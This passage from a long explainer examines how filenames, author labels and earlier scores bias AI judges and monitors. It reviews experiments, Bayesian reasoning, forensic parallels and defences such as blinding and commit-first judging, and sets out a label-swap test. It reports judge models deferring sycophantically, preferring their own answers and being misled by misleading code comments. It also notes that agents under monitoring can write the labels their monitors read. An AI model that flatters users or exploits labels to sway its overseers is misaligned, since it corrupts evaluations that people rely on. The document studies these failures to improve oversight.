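drift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

which is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for opposite ones. The paper reports drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and concludes that they substantially rewrote their rationales. These figures are hard to accept as average distances. A drift of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, and two comments on the same pair of summaries should be much more alike than that. The figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

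In either case, drift was about as high with placebo labels, so the drift doesn't show that judges adapted their reasons to the label's meaning. Almost any change to a prompt can alter the wording of the reply.

Another measure is the share of rationales whose embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. This was about 43% for Mistral, 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three models. The paper gives no comparable figure for rationales written without labels, so we can't tell from these shares whether the labels had any effect.

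In a further test, the judges gave verdicts with flipped labels and were then told the true ones. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts with the direct protocol and 5–22% with proof-before-preference. Under the direct protocol, Mistral changed 76% even though it had chosen the first summary every time with both sets of labels, so it was probably responding to the correction itself.

The experiment therefore shows that adding labels can change both the verdicts and the rationales of small models. It is much weaker evidence that judges invent reasons to fit a label. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

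### Attention and uncertainty inside the model

Researchers can also look for a label's influence inside the model, without relying on what the judge writes. In *Label Effects*, Sun and colleagues examined six open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B, as they rated the trustworthiness of answers to health questions. The models returned only scores, so they could not acknowledge the label.

When a language model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, which researchers call attention weights. Sun and colleagues took the weights from the last layer at the moment the model gave its rating, and calculated

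attention density = total attention to a region ÷ number of tokens in it

All six models had a higher density for the label than for the answer, and the difference was larger when the label named a human author. In a parallel experiment, 40 people also looked more at the label when it named a human author, and more at the answer when it named an AI.

A label can have a higher density of attention than an answer and still receive less attention in total. If an 8-token label gets twice as much attention per token as a 200-token answer, the label receives about 7% of the attention to the two regions (16 ÷ 216).

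Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty from the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible ratings:

entropy = −Σ p(y) log p(y), for ratings y from 1 to 5

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one rating and about 1.61 if all five are equally likely. It was generally higher when the answer was labeled as written by AI. A placebo label reading only "TAG" gave about the same entropy as the human label, which suggests that the meaning of the AI label, rather than the presence of a label, made the models less certain.

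Attention is weak evidence that a label caused a score. The same placebo often drew the most attention of the three labels, yet its trust scores were closer to the human label's than to the AI label's. Attention weights measure how much a model draws on a token, but they don't show whether the token raises or lowers the score. Looking only at the last layer can also miss some of the label's influence, because earlier layers may already have carried information from the label into other tokens.

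Sun and colleagues treat attention and entropy as correlates of the label effect, not explanations of it. To show that a model's internal activity causes the effect, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the score changes, as Xu and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B.

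## When is a label evidence rather than a source of bias?

A label is evidence when it is more common on good work than on bad, or the reverse, and adds information the judge can't get from the work itself. Many labels meet the first condition. Reviewed code probably has fewer faults than unreviewed code, and experts usually explain their subject better than non-experts do. A judge that ignored such labels would lose information.

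In label-swap experiments, the researcher decides which text gets which label, often at random, so the label has no connection with quality, but nobody tells the judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues, for example, presented random prior scores as genuine ones. A judge that has learned to trust such labels will look biased in the experiment, although the same habit might make it more accurate in ordinary use. That possibility is a serious objection to calling the results bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* classes metadata labels as non-evidential, so it counts any response to them as an error.

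The objection shows that responding to a label can be rational, but not that judges respond by the right amount or that every judge should use the label.

### How far a label should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of a fault after seeing the label = odds before × likelihood ratio

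likelihood ratio = P(label | faulty) ÷ P(label | sound)

Suppose that 20% of patches are faulty, and that 60% of the faulty ones and 90% of the sound ones carry the mark "reviewed". The odds of a fault are 0.25 at first (0.2 ÷ 0.8) and the likelihood ratio is 0.67 (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The new odds are 0.17, which is a chance of about 14%. Counting 1,000 patches gives the same answer:

| | Marked "reviewed" | Not marked |
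|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 |
| Sound | 720 | 80 |
| Share faulty | 14% | 50% |

The mark is weak evidence that a patch is sound, because most faulty patches have it too. A missing mark is much stronger evidence of a fault, since it raises the chance of one from 20% to 50%.

A judge that lowers its estimate that a patch is faulty from 20% to 2% because of the mark has given the mark too much weight. That drop would be right only if the mark were about 12 times as common on sound patches as on faulty ones. It is only 1.5 times as common, which justifies a drop to about 14%. If a researcher assigns the mark at random, it carries no information (the likelihood ratio is 1), and the right estimate is 20%. A judge that estimates 14% in that experiment has reasonably assumed that the mark is as informative as usual, but a judge that estimates 2% would be wrong outside the experiment too. To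 tell these judges apart, a researcher needs to know how informative the mark normally is, which label swaps don't measure.

The calculation assumes that the judge knows nothing about the patch except the mark. Once the judge has read the code, the likelihood ratio should be calculated from faulty and sound patches that look like this one. If the judge has run the program and watched it crash, the mark should hardly matter. Some of the largest effects are therefore hard to defend. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, the labels "educated" and "uneducated" determined about three-quarters of Qwen's choices between short stories. Relying on the labels that much would make sense only if an author's education were a better guide to a story's quality than the story itself.

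### Do models follow reliable sources more?

Current models follow a source more when it seems more reliable, as a rational judge should. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models switched to that answer more often when the claim's source was described as more accurate on earlier questions, and they followed apparently credible sources more than the user. It made little difference whether the user would see the answer, which suggests the models were treating the claim as evidence and not just trying to please.

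Whether a model shifted its judgment by the right amount depends on how confident it was beforehand, which is usually unknown. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude Haiku 4.5, to estimate the chance of an outcome, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, and the chance of the outcome given the evidence. It then used Bayes' rule to calculate the last figure from the others. The models' stated figures typically differed from the calculated ones by 20 to 45 percentage points, even when the prompt contained no one's opinion. Adding the user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted. Most of these models are small or old, so the gap may be narrower in current ones.

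Some label effects aren't rational under any assumption. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, for example, meaningless badges influenced the small judges, though a judge that treats labels as evidence should respond to what they mean.

Training a judge to resist labels could also make it ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers when someone suggested a different one. Half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. It adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as reliable, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

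Deference to users and responsiveness to reliable sources seem to share some of the same internal mechanisms. When researchers set to zero 1,000 internal weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A correct adjustment for a label becomes an error when someone repeats it. Suppose the AI judge lowers its estimate from 20% to 14% because of the "reviewed" mark. A manager then sees both the estimate and the mark, and adjusts for the mark again. The odds fall from 1/6 to 1/9 (1/6 × 2/3), which is a chance of 10%, although nobody has learned anything new. Five such adjustments would lower the original 20% to about 3%.

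*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be somewhat better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker than two independent reports. AI judges that have all seen the same label are similar to those two newspapers, because each adds its own reading of the work but their verdicts share the label as a source.

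Treating such verdicts as independent is correlation neglect, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) surveys how it arises when people learn from one another. People who rely heavily on their own information, even out of overconfidence, give later observers more to learn from. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies two separate losses when a person and an AI draw on overlapping evidence. The AI's estimate adds less new information, and a person who doesn't notice the overlap gives the shared evidence too much weight.

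### Three different tasks

Whether a judge should use an informative label depends on what its verdict is for:

- **Estimating the truth from everything available.** A team that has to decide which patches to test first wants the best possible guess, so its judge should use the "reviewed" mark.
- **Assessing the substance alone.** A mark for an essay is supposed to describe the essay. The student's previous grades may predict its quality well, but they don't belong in the mark.
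- **Giving an independent second opinion.** If somebody will later combine the verdict with the label, the verdict must not already include the label.

Forensic scientists have argued about this distinction for years, because a court combines their findings with other evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Curley and colleagues question the methods and realism of such experiments in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*. Defenders of using context point out that it can make an examiner more accurate, since people who confess are often guilty.

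In *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) accept that point but still think the examiner should not see the context. Suppose a fingerprint is too poor to identify anyone, but the examiner knows that DNA from the same print matches the suspect, and so reports a match. The examiner is probably right, but the court then treats the fingerprint as a second match and counts the DNA twice. They conclude that an expert following a defined procedure should use only the evidence the procedure is meant to take in, while the court should consider all the evidence.

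*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) estimates how much incriminating context could weaken a fingerprint match as evidence. In a model fitted to real examiners' decisions, a reported match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. If the context led examiners to accept a somewhat lower degree of similarity, this ratio could fall to about 39. In a simplified legal system with one eyewitness and one examiner, a similar change raised the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62% to 74%, but roughly quadrupled the share of innocent suspects convicted, from 1.6% to 6.3%. These results come from a model, and as Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge, nobody has measured the effect on real verdicts.

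Thompson also gives a test for which context an examiner may use. Information is relevant to the task if it changes how likely the observed evidence would be, assuming that the prints match or that they don't. Knowing that a print was left on a curved surface is relevant because the curve distorts the print, but knowing that the suspect confessed is not, because a confession makes guilt more likely without affecting what a matching print would look like.

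The test also works for AI judges. A note that a program was written for an old version of Python passes the test because it affects how the judge should read the code. Comments that explain the program's purpose also pass, which is why stripping them can reduce accuracy. The filename "buggy_version.py" fails. The "reviewed" mark may partly pass. If reviewers catch the obvious faults, any fault left in a reviewed patch is probably subtle, and the judge can look for subtle faults.

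### When earlier ratings help

Seeing an earlier rating sometimes makes people more accurate. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) tested ways of rechecking exam marks in England, using 32 examiners and three exam units. Reviewers who saw the original marks came closer to a script's estimated true score than a single examiner who marked it blind. The estimate was the average of the blind marks, which if anything should have favoured blind marking. Pairs of examiners who marked blind and then agreed on a mark did best, beating the review by 5 to 6% of scripts.

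A genuine earlier mark helps a second examiner because it contains another person's reading of the work, but seeing it can make the average of the two marks less accurate. Suppose that two examiners' marks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 marks. If the second examiner sees the first mark and moves halfway towards it, the standard deviation of the second mark's error falls to 2.8 (4 ÷ √2). If the exam board then averages the two marks, the first examiner's reading has three-quarters of the weight, and the standard deviation of the final error is 3.2 (4 × √(0.75² + 0.25²)), compared with 2.8 if the second examiner had marked blind.

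Closer agreement between examiners does not prove that the marking is better. Ofqual cites a 1979 study in which first and second marks correlated at 0.94 when the second examiner saw the first marks and at 0.87 when they were hidden. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* points out that the second examiner may have used the first one's notes well or simply been influenced by them.

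Medical studies can compare verdicts with better evidence of the truth. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) had 225 specialists diagnose 100 skin samples and checked the diagnoses against an expert panel's consensus. Single specialists were right 65.3% of the time. Combining three opinions raised accuracy to practically the same level whether the specialists worked blind (69.2%) or saw the earlier diagnoses (69.9%). But when the combined diagnosis was wrong, all three specialists agreed on it in 29.9% of cases if they had seen the earlier diagnoses, compared with 19.0% if they had worked blind. Seeing earlier opinions therefore made disagreement, which is a useful warning, rarer. The third specialist was also more confident after agreeing with the other two.

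*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader of a woman's first mammogram wanted further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Of the women called back, 20.6% had cancer where second readers could see the first reader's decision and 22.1% where they couldn't. But screening centres chose their own method, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

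The model in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* predicts that when people in a group share estimates, individual accuracy should improve much more than collective accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Giving some members more influence helped when a few first guesses were wildly too high, and did harm when the guesses were more evenly spread. Scores from 0 to 10 can't be wildly too high, so AI judges may have less to gain from seeing one another's scores, although the study tested only open-ended estimates by people.

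Earlier ratings help only if they are informative, which random scores are not. In *Social information use in adolescents*, participants' second estimates improved after they saw other people's, but the researchers had chosen estimates that mostly pointed towards the truth.

### Labels that the author controls

A label loses its value if the author of the work can add it freely. In the example, "reviewed" is informative because only 60% of faulty patches have it, compared with 90% of sound ones. If programmers learn that the judge trusts the word and type it themselves, the share of faulty patches with the label could also rise to 90%. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the correct estimate of the chance that a labeled patch is faulty would return to 20%. A judge that still said 14% would be underestimating that chance.

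Models don't seem to give enough weight to who supplied a label. Shapira and colleagues told models either that a lookup tool had returned an answer or that the user said it had. The user's report moved most models nearly as much as the tool's result, although a user can type anything. Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness when invented references swayed some of the judges they tested. The risk is greatest in monitoring, where the agent under review writes many of the labels. A mark that a separate system adds after a recorded review is better evidence, if the agent can't edit it.

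### Labels that are unfair to use

A label can be predictive and still be unfair to use. Suppose that patches from programmers in one country contained more faults on average. A judge applying Bayes' rule would then rate every patch from that country as more likely to be faulty, and a careful programmer there could do nothing about it. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the unfairness of judging individuals by their group's average.

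Thompson's model contains a similar conflict. When 90% of suspects are guilty, a lower threshold for reporting a match gives better results overall, even if one false conviction counts as much as ten false acquittals. But the lower threshold also increases every innocent suspect's risk of false conviction. Thompson cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who argues that Western legal systems have traditionally prioritized limiting that risk over achieving the best overall result.

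When a judge is meant to assess only the substance of a statement, the author's nationality is irrelevant, whether or not it predicts anything. DeepSeek rejected a statement on Taiwan because its author was supposedly Chinese, although the label did not change the argument. It is harder to say which labels are legitimate evidence when the judge is supposed to use everything available, such as when it decides whose code to check first. The developer then has to decide which labels the judge may not use, and accept some loss of accuracy.

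## Does removing labels work, and what does it cost?

Removing a label works if the label never reaches the judge. But it also removes any useful information that goes with the label, and the blank left behind can lower the score. Leaving the label in and telling the judge to ignore it is much less reliable.

### Deleting the label

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend deleting earlier scores from the prompt wherever the workflow allows. They did not test deletion as a separate remedy, but their blind condition is equivalent. In other experiments, redacting descriptions restored the detection of flaws in code, and starting a fresh conversation made monitors more accurate when judging their own actions.

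A crude filter can also delete information the judge needs. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had four small open models rate answers from 1 to 5, where each answer was known to be right or wrong. When the prompt included the correct answer, right answers averaged 4.90 and wrong ones 1.60. Without it, the averages were 3.91 and 2.32, so the gap shrank by about half. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that explanations of unfamiliar requests consistently helped safety judges on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. A developer should therefore delete particular labels and keep the rest of the context.

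### Why a blank is not neutral

On Popov's four human-written texts, all three judges gave lower scores under the plain filename than under a human name. If a teacher removed the names from only half of the essays before these judges graded them, those essays would lose about 0.1 to 0.25 points just for lacking a name.

Marioriyad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled a text as coming from "an unknown source". Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured "human" over "unknown" by 7 percentage points on explanations and 6 on stories, and "AI" over "unknown" by 3 and 2. The shifts towards "AI" are small enough to be chance, although GPT-4o's verdicts leaned the same way. "Unknown" still describes the author, so it may not have the same effect as an empty space.

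Judges don't always give the lowest marks when a label or earlier score is missing. Gemini 4 Argon gave Popov's texts lower marks under AI names than under the plain filename, and most judges gave higher marks when they saw no earlier score than when they saw a low one.

Hiding authors' names from human reviewers can remove an advantage for some authors, but it can also make reviewers stricter overall. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin compared reviewers who saw authors' names with reviewers who didn't at a computer science conference. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. In *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (1991), an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, Blank found that referees who didn't know the author's identity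 were more critical and accepted fewer papers.

The remedy is to remove labels in the same way from everything that will be compared. The blank left in place of a name then has the same average effect on every essay, so that effect can't change their ranking. It can still change which essays pass, because a pass mark set on named essays may be too high for anonymous ones.

Some developers replace a label with a uniform placeholder instead of deleting it. In one condition of *Beyond Consensus* (2026), AI judges discussed their assessments without seeing one another's scores. The researchers removed the score fields, replaced every number in the written comments with the same placeholder, and told the judges they had done so. A comment such as "an excellent answer" can still reveal roughly what the score was. Placeholders also have to be identical, because in *Faithful or Fabricated?* even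 meaningless badges changed the choices of small judge models.

### What blinding cannot hide

Removing the labels from a text can leave other clues to its author. Popov points out that scrambling the metadata doesn't remove invisible watermarks, the words a model overuses or the rhythm of its sentences. A reviewer may also be able to look up the author. Blank ran her experiment before economists put working papers online, but a referee today can search for the title. An AI judge with web access could do the same, or might have seen the paper during training.

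Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising an answer's style reduces a judge's preference for its own work. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then compared pairs of unlabelled answers, one right and one wrong. In pairs where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, judges that recognised it were much more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.63).

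Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer and to prefer it. People who compared 500 original and altered answers found them equal in quality. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge's preference for its own answer grew, although the researchers had expected it to shrink again.

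Their explanation is that, once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. A judge that takes a wrong answer to be correct will prefer it whoever wrote it, and no blinding can correct that. Disguising the style is therefore worth trying only to stop judges from recognizing the author.

### Telling the judge to ignore the label

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt. One warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The other asked it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. These are the average scores, from 0 to 5, for one summary:

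| Added instruction | No metadata | With a low earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the shift. The warning recovered about half of the points lost when metadata was present, but it also raised scores without metadata, so the gap stayed about the same. With the warning, the size of the earlier score had almost no effect, but the presence of metadata still lowered the judge's score.

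The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 classified the 441 marketing messages. The table gives the number of correct classifications, calculated from the published rates:

| Added instruction | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

On the 219 messages that an older model had classified correctly, the warning removed the estimated loss. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present (95% interval for the change: −5.0 to +4.6 percentage points). The remaining loss came from the messages the older model had misclassified. On the summary, the warning increased tokens per call by 6%, and the step-by-step analysis increased them by 18%. These results come from only one judge, one summary and one set of messages, so they can't show when a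 warning will work.

Thornton told models reviewing code to treat all comments as untrusted. When the code contained misleading comments, the models missed 4 flaws that they had found without comments, compared with 14 under the ordinary prompt and 10 under a prompt that prescribed a fixed method of analysis. Part of this difference may be random, since the models gained about as many detections with misleading comments as they lost.

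An instruction to ignore something can also backfire. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and compared each decision with the one the same model made without that information. They measured each decision as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The table shows the average distance from the blind decision:

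| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved individual decisions further from the blind ones, even though most of the average differences between groups became smaller. An audit that compared only group averages would have made the instructions look partly successful.

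The last row matters for anyone who tries to blind a judge partway through a conversation. The model had a clean version of the case and was told to consider nothing else, but the original was still in its context.

### Committing to an answer first

Step-by-step reasoning may fail because the judge reasons with the suggested answer already in view. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics by training a model to write answers that it would itself approve, until it produced many wrong answers that looked right. The judge accepted 71.9% of these wrong answers when it had to work through the problem while evaluating them, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the suggested one, even though the suggested answer was still in the prompt.

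There is a simple limit on the errors of a judge that commits first. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − share of those problems the judge solves

In Zhou's experiment, this ceiling was 7%. With this method, a filename or an author's name should have little effect, since the verdict depends on whether two answers match, but Zhou didn't test labels. The method also needs a question with a definite answer, because two good essays on the same subject won't match.

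The price is that the judge's own mistakes become the standard. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs in 12 rounds of eight, keeping the two highest-scoring programs each time as models for the next round. Half of the score came from tests that the search could see and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Each task had two runs of 96 programs:

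| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read a length of time from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, Opus had praised the line that contained the bug. Committing to a correct solution first removed the problem completely. On the second task, Opus's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault looked correct to it. Two other tasks showed no problem under either method because Sonnet solved them easily.

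The failure was predictable, because Opus failed all three times when Gozel asked it to solve the second task directly, as did the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Twelve such attempts across the four tasks cost about 15 pence with Opus. Having a judge commit to an answer first is therefore a good defence on tasks the judge can solve, and a developer with reliable tests can cheaply check whether it can solve them.

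### Averaging over judges and labels

Averaging twenty scores from the same judge for "failed_draft.md" reduces random variation but doesn't remove the filename's effect, which is present in every score. Adding a different judge helps only if its bias differs. In Popov's second study, all three judges penalised AI labels by similar amounts, so their average score for text labelled as AI would still be about 0.12 points too low.

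Averaging ratings across judges can hide their biases when those biases differ. Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate the same answers with and without the opinions of six named people. Mistral 7B tended to raise its ratings when all six people were right and lower them when all six were wrong. Four of the other judges did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed on that set of questions. A panel's average could therefore stay steady even if most of its judges changed their ratings, which is why they recommend reporting each judge separately.

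Requiring several judges to agree isn't reliable either. Zhou combined judges from three model families and counted an answer as correct only if all three accepted it. The panel still accepted 581 wrong answers (55%), compared with about 497 expected if the judges' errors had been independent. UZH's article on Germani and Spitale's study suggests checking a verdict with a second model, but a second model that has seen the same label may repeat the error.

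Another option is to score each text under every label and average the results. This gives all texts the same persistent bias, but some document-specific bias remains. For Sonnet, the document-specific bias under a single label had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on the human-written texts. If the effects of six labels on a text were independent, averaging would reduce this to about 0.09 (0.22 ÷ √6). Scoring a text six times would cost about two cents at Popov's prices. Deleting the filename is simpler, so averaging makes most sense when the judge has to see some name.

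### Four defences for code review

Evidence from outside the judge avoids the problem of shared errors. Thornton tried this on programs with known security flaws and misleading comments, by giving the models the findings of a conventional code scanner and asking them to verify each one. The other defences were removing all comments, reviewing the code both with and without comments and counting a flaw found either time, and warning the model about suspicious comments. The table shows the share of flaws found:

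| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Perplexity Sonar Pro | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | not given |
| Comments removed | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Two reviews | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Scanner findings | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Suspicious comments flagged | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 95.1% |

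Scanner findings worked best and needed only one review. They also caught 27 of 57 flaws that models had missed, compared with 20 for two reviews, 17 for removing comments and none for flagging suspicious comments. Thornton advises against removing comments, because the weaker models lost useful context.

DeepSeek's fall from 93% to 89% is weak evidence against removing comments. It only returned DeepSeek to its result on code that never had comments, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The removed comments were also misleading. Removing accurate comments could do more harm, but this comparison didn't test that.

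The gains for the stronger models are doubtful too, because the first row seems to cover a harder mix of programs than the others. The percentages in the other rows fit 290 reviews per model, which would be 100 programs with each of two kinds of comment and 30 programs with each of three other kinds. Those 30 programs were easier, and Opus found every flaw in them when they had no comments. If Opus found flaws at the same rates as in uncommented code, it would score 96.6% on that mix without any defence ((200 × 0.95 + 90 × 1) ÷ 290).

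The test also favored the scanner, because it included only flaws that scanners could detect. In ordinary use, a scanner misses some flaws and raises false alarms. The test included no safe programs, so it can't show how often a false alarm would mislead the model. The keyword scoring could also give a model credit for repeating the scanner's findings.

### Judging first and seeing the label later

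Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a forensic method for cases where an examiner will eventually need the context. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the first analysis within limits, but the original record stays on file so anyone can see what changed.

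An AI judge could follow the same order:

1. A program replaces the names, earlier scores and other labels with uniform placeholders.
2. The judge scores the work in a new conversation, and the program saves the score and the rationale.
3. A second call supplies the saved verdict and the label, and asks whether the label justifies a change and why.
4. The program stores both verdicts, so that a person can review any difference.

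The results with redacted versions show that the first call has to exclude the label completely. The program should also do the redacting, rather than leaving it to the model. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 consult a blind copy of itself, it did so in only 24–35% of cases under the two most suitable instructions. In 18–33% of those calls, it left in a pronoun that revealed the person's gender.

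Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate an answer blind and then report whether the context changes the rating, but they didn't test it. No published study seems to have tested the whole sequence on an AI judge that grades work.

The closest test is in another part of Christian and Mazor's study, which gave each model the answer of a correctly blinded copy of itself. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

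The method worked less well when the models judged disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 adopted the blind verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some bias towards the user remained. But the record showed each departure from the blind verdict, which would not have been visible if the model had given only an informed verdict.

The sequence roughly doubles the number of calls, and the judge may anchor on its saved verdict. Anchoring would help if the label is irrelevant, but it would lead the judge to give too little weight to a label that is good evidence.

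### What current tools withhold

Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation tools, including OpenAI Evals, LangChain and DeepEval. In 24 of the prompts, the judge could sensibly have been asked to commit to its own answer before seeing the one it grades, but none required this. Each put the question, the answer and any reference in a single call, so none could reveal information in stages. Nine asked for step-by-step reasoning with the answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's experiment. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt by a typing error that developers had copied along with it.

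The audit didn't check whether these tools remove names or other metadata. Thirteen of the prompts supply a reference answer, which is usually worth keeping.

Some projects withhold more, as Anthropic does from its auto mode monitor. *The Severance Problem* (2026), a study of how well AI assistants take a user's circumstances into account, hid the assistant's instructions from the judge because the instructions sorted personal information into categories much like those in the test profiles. A judge that read them might have favoured answers organised in the same way.

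## How can users test their own judge for label bias?

Users can run a label swap on their own documents with their usual software and settings. Published results are a poor substitute, because the effect of a label varies with the judge, the document and how the file reaches the judge. The test is also cheap. Popov paid about a third of a cent per score in his first study.

Suppose a college uses an AI judge to mark essays from 0 to 10 and adds "_resit" to the filename when a student is retaking an assignment. The college wants to know whether that word lowers the mark.

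### Setting up the label swap

1. List every cue that reaches the judge. Save the complete prompt for a few real essays and look for names, dates, earlier marks, comments and folder paths. If the software removes filenames before the judge sees them, renaming the files will test nothing.
2. Choose real documents, from weak to strong, with plenty near the pass mark. Leave out essays that already get the highest or lowest possible mark, because a label can move those in only one direction. A test of a monitor should include actions that its own model has just produced, since fixed examples can hide a bias.
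3. Make versions that differ in one cue, such as "essay.md" and "essay_resit.md". A program should do the renaming, so that the text stays identical.
4. Add a placebo label, such as "essay_k47qz.md", which is as long as the real label but has no obvious meaning. Add a second copy of "essay.md" as well.
5. Put all the calls in random order. If the "_resit" calls all ran last, an update to the judge in the meantime could look like an effect of the label. A judge that compares two essays should see each pair in both orders.
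6. Start a new conversation for each call, so that the judge never sees its earlier marks.
7. Record both the score and the final decision, such as pass or fail.

The placebo shows how much of the effect comes from having any label at all. If the college's essays average 6.5 as "essay.md", 6.4 with the placebo and 6.1 with "_resit", the word "resit" itself accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.4-point drop. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Qwen2.5 7B reasoned through set criteria and chose the second of two summaries in 104 of 1,000 comparisons without labels, but in 770 with meaningless badges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool for testing judges. The paper reports tests of layout changes, such as extra blank lines, on three test sets. On two of them, judges did worse after these changes than after any other kind of edit, although each test used only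 ten samples.

The second copy of "essay.md" shows how large a difference can arise by chance. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. They gave a Qwen model identical prompts but labelled them as different versions in their own records. With two calls per version, the usual measure of variation between prompts was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Correcting for the randomness of individual calls brought it to −0.005.

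Lowering the temperature would make the scores less random, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it can change what the test measures. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, its repeated verdicts became almost identical, but the measured effect of the prompt's wording rose nearly fivefold. The same could happen with labels, which they didn't test, so the college should keep its usual temperature.

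### How many scores to collect

Popov chose his sample size with this formula:

N = kσ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ Δ²

- N is the number of scores needed for each filename, across all the documents.
- σ is the standard deviation of the scores after allowing for differences between documents and filenames. Popov's figure of 0.536 came from a pilot of 484 calls to a free model.
- Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, here 0.1 points.
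- z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm if the label has no effect.
- z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ.
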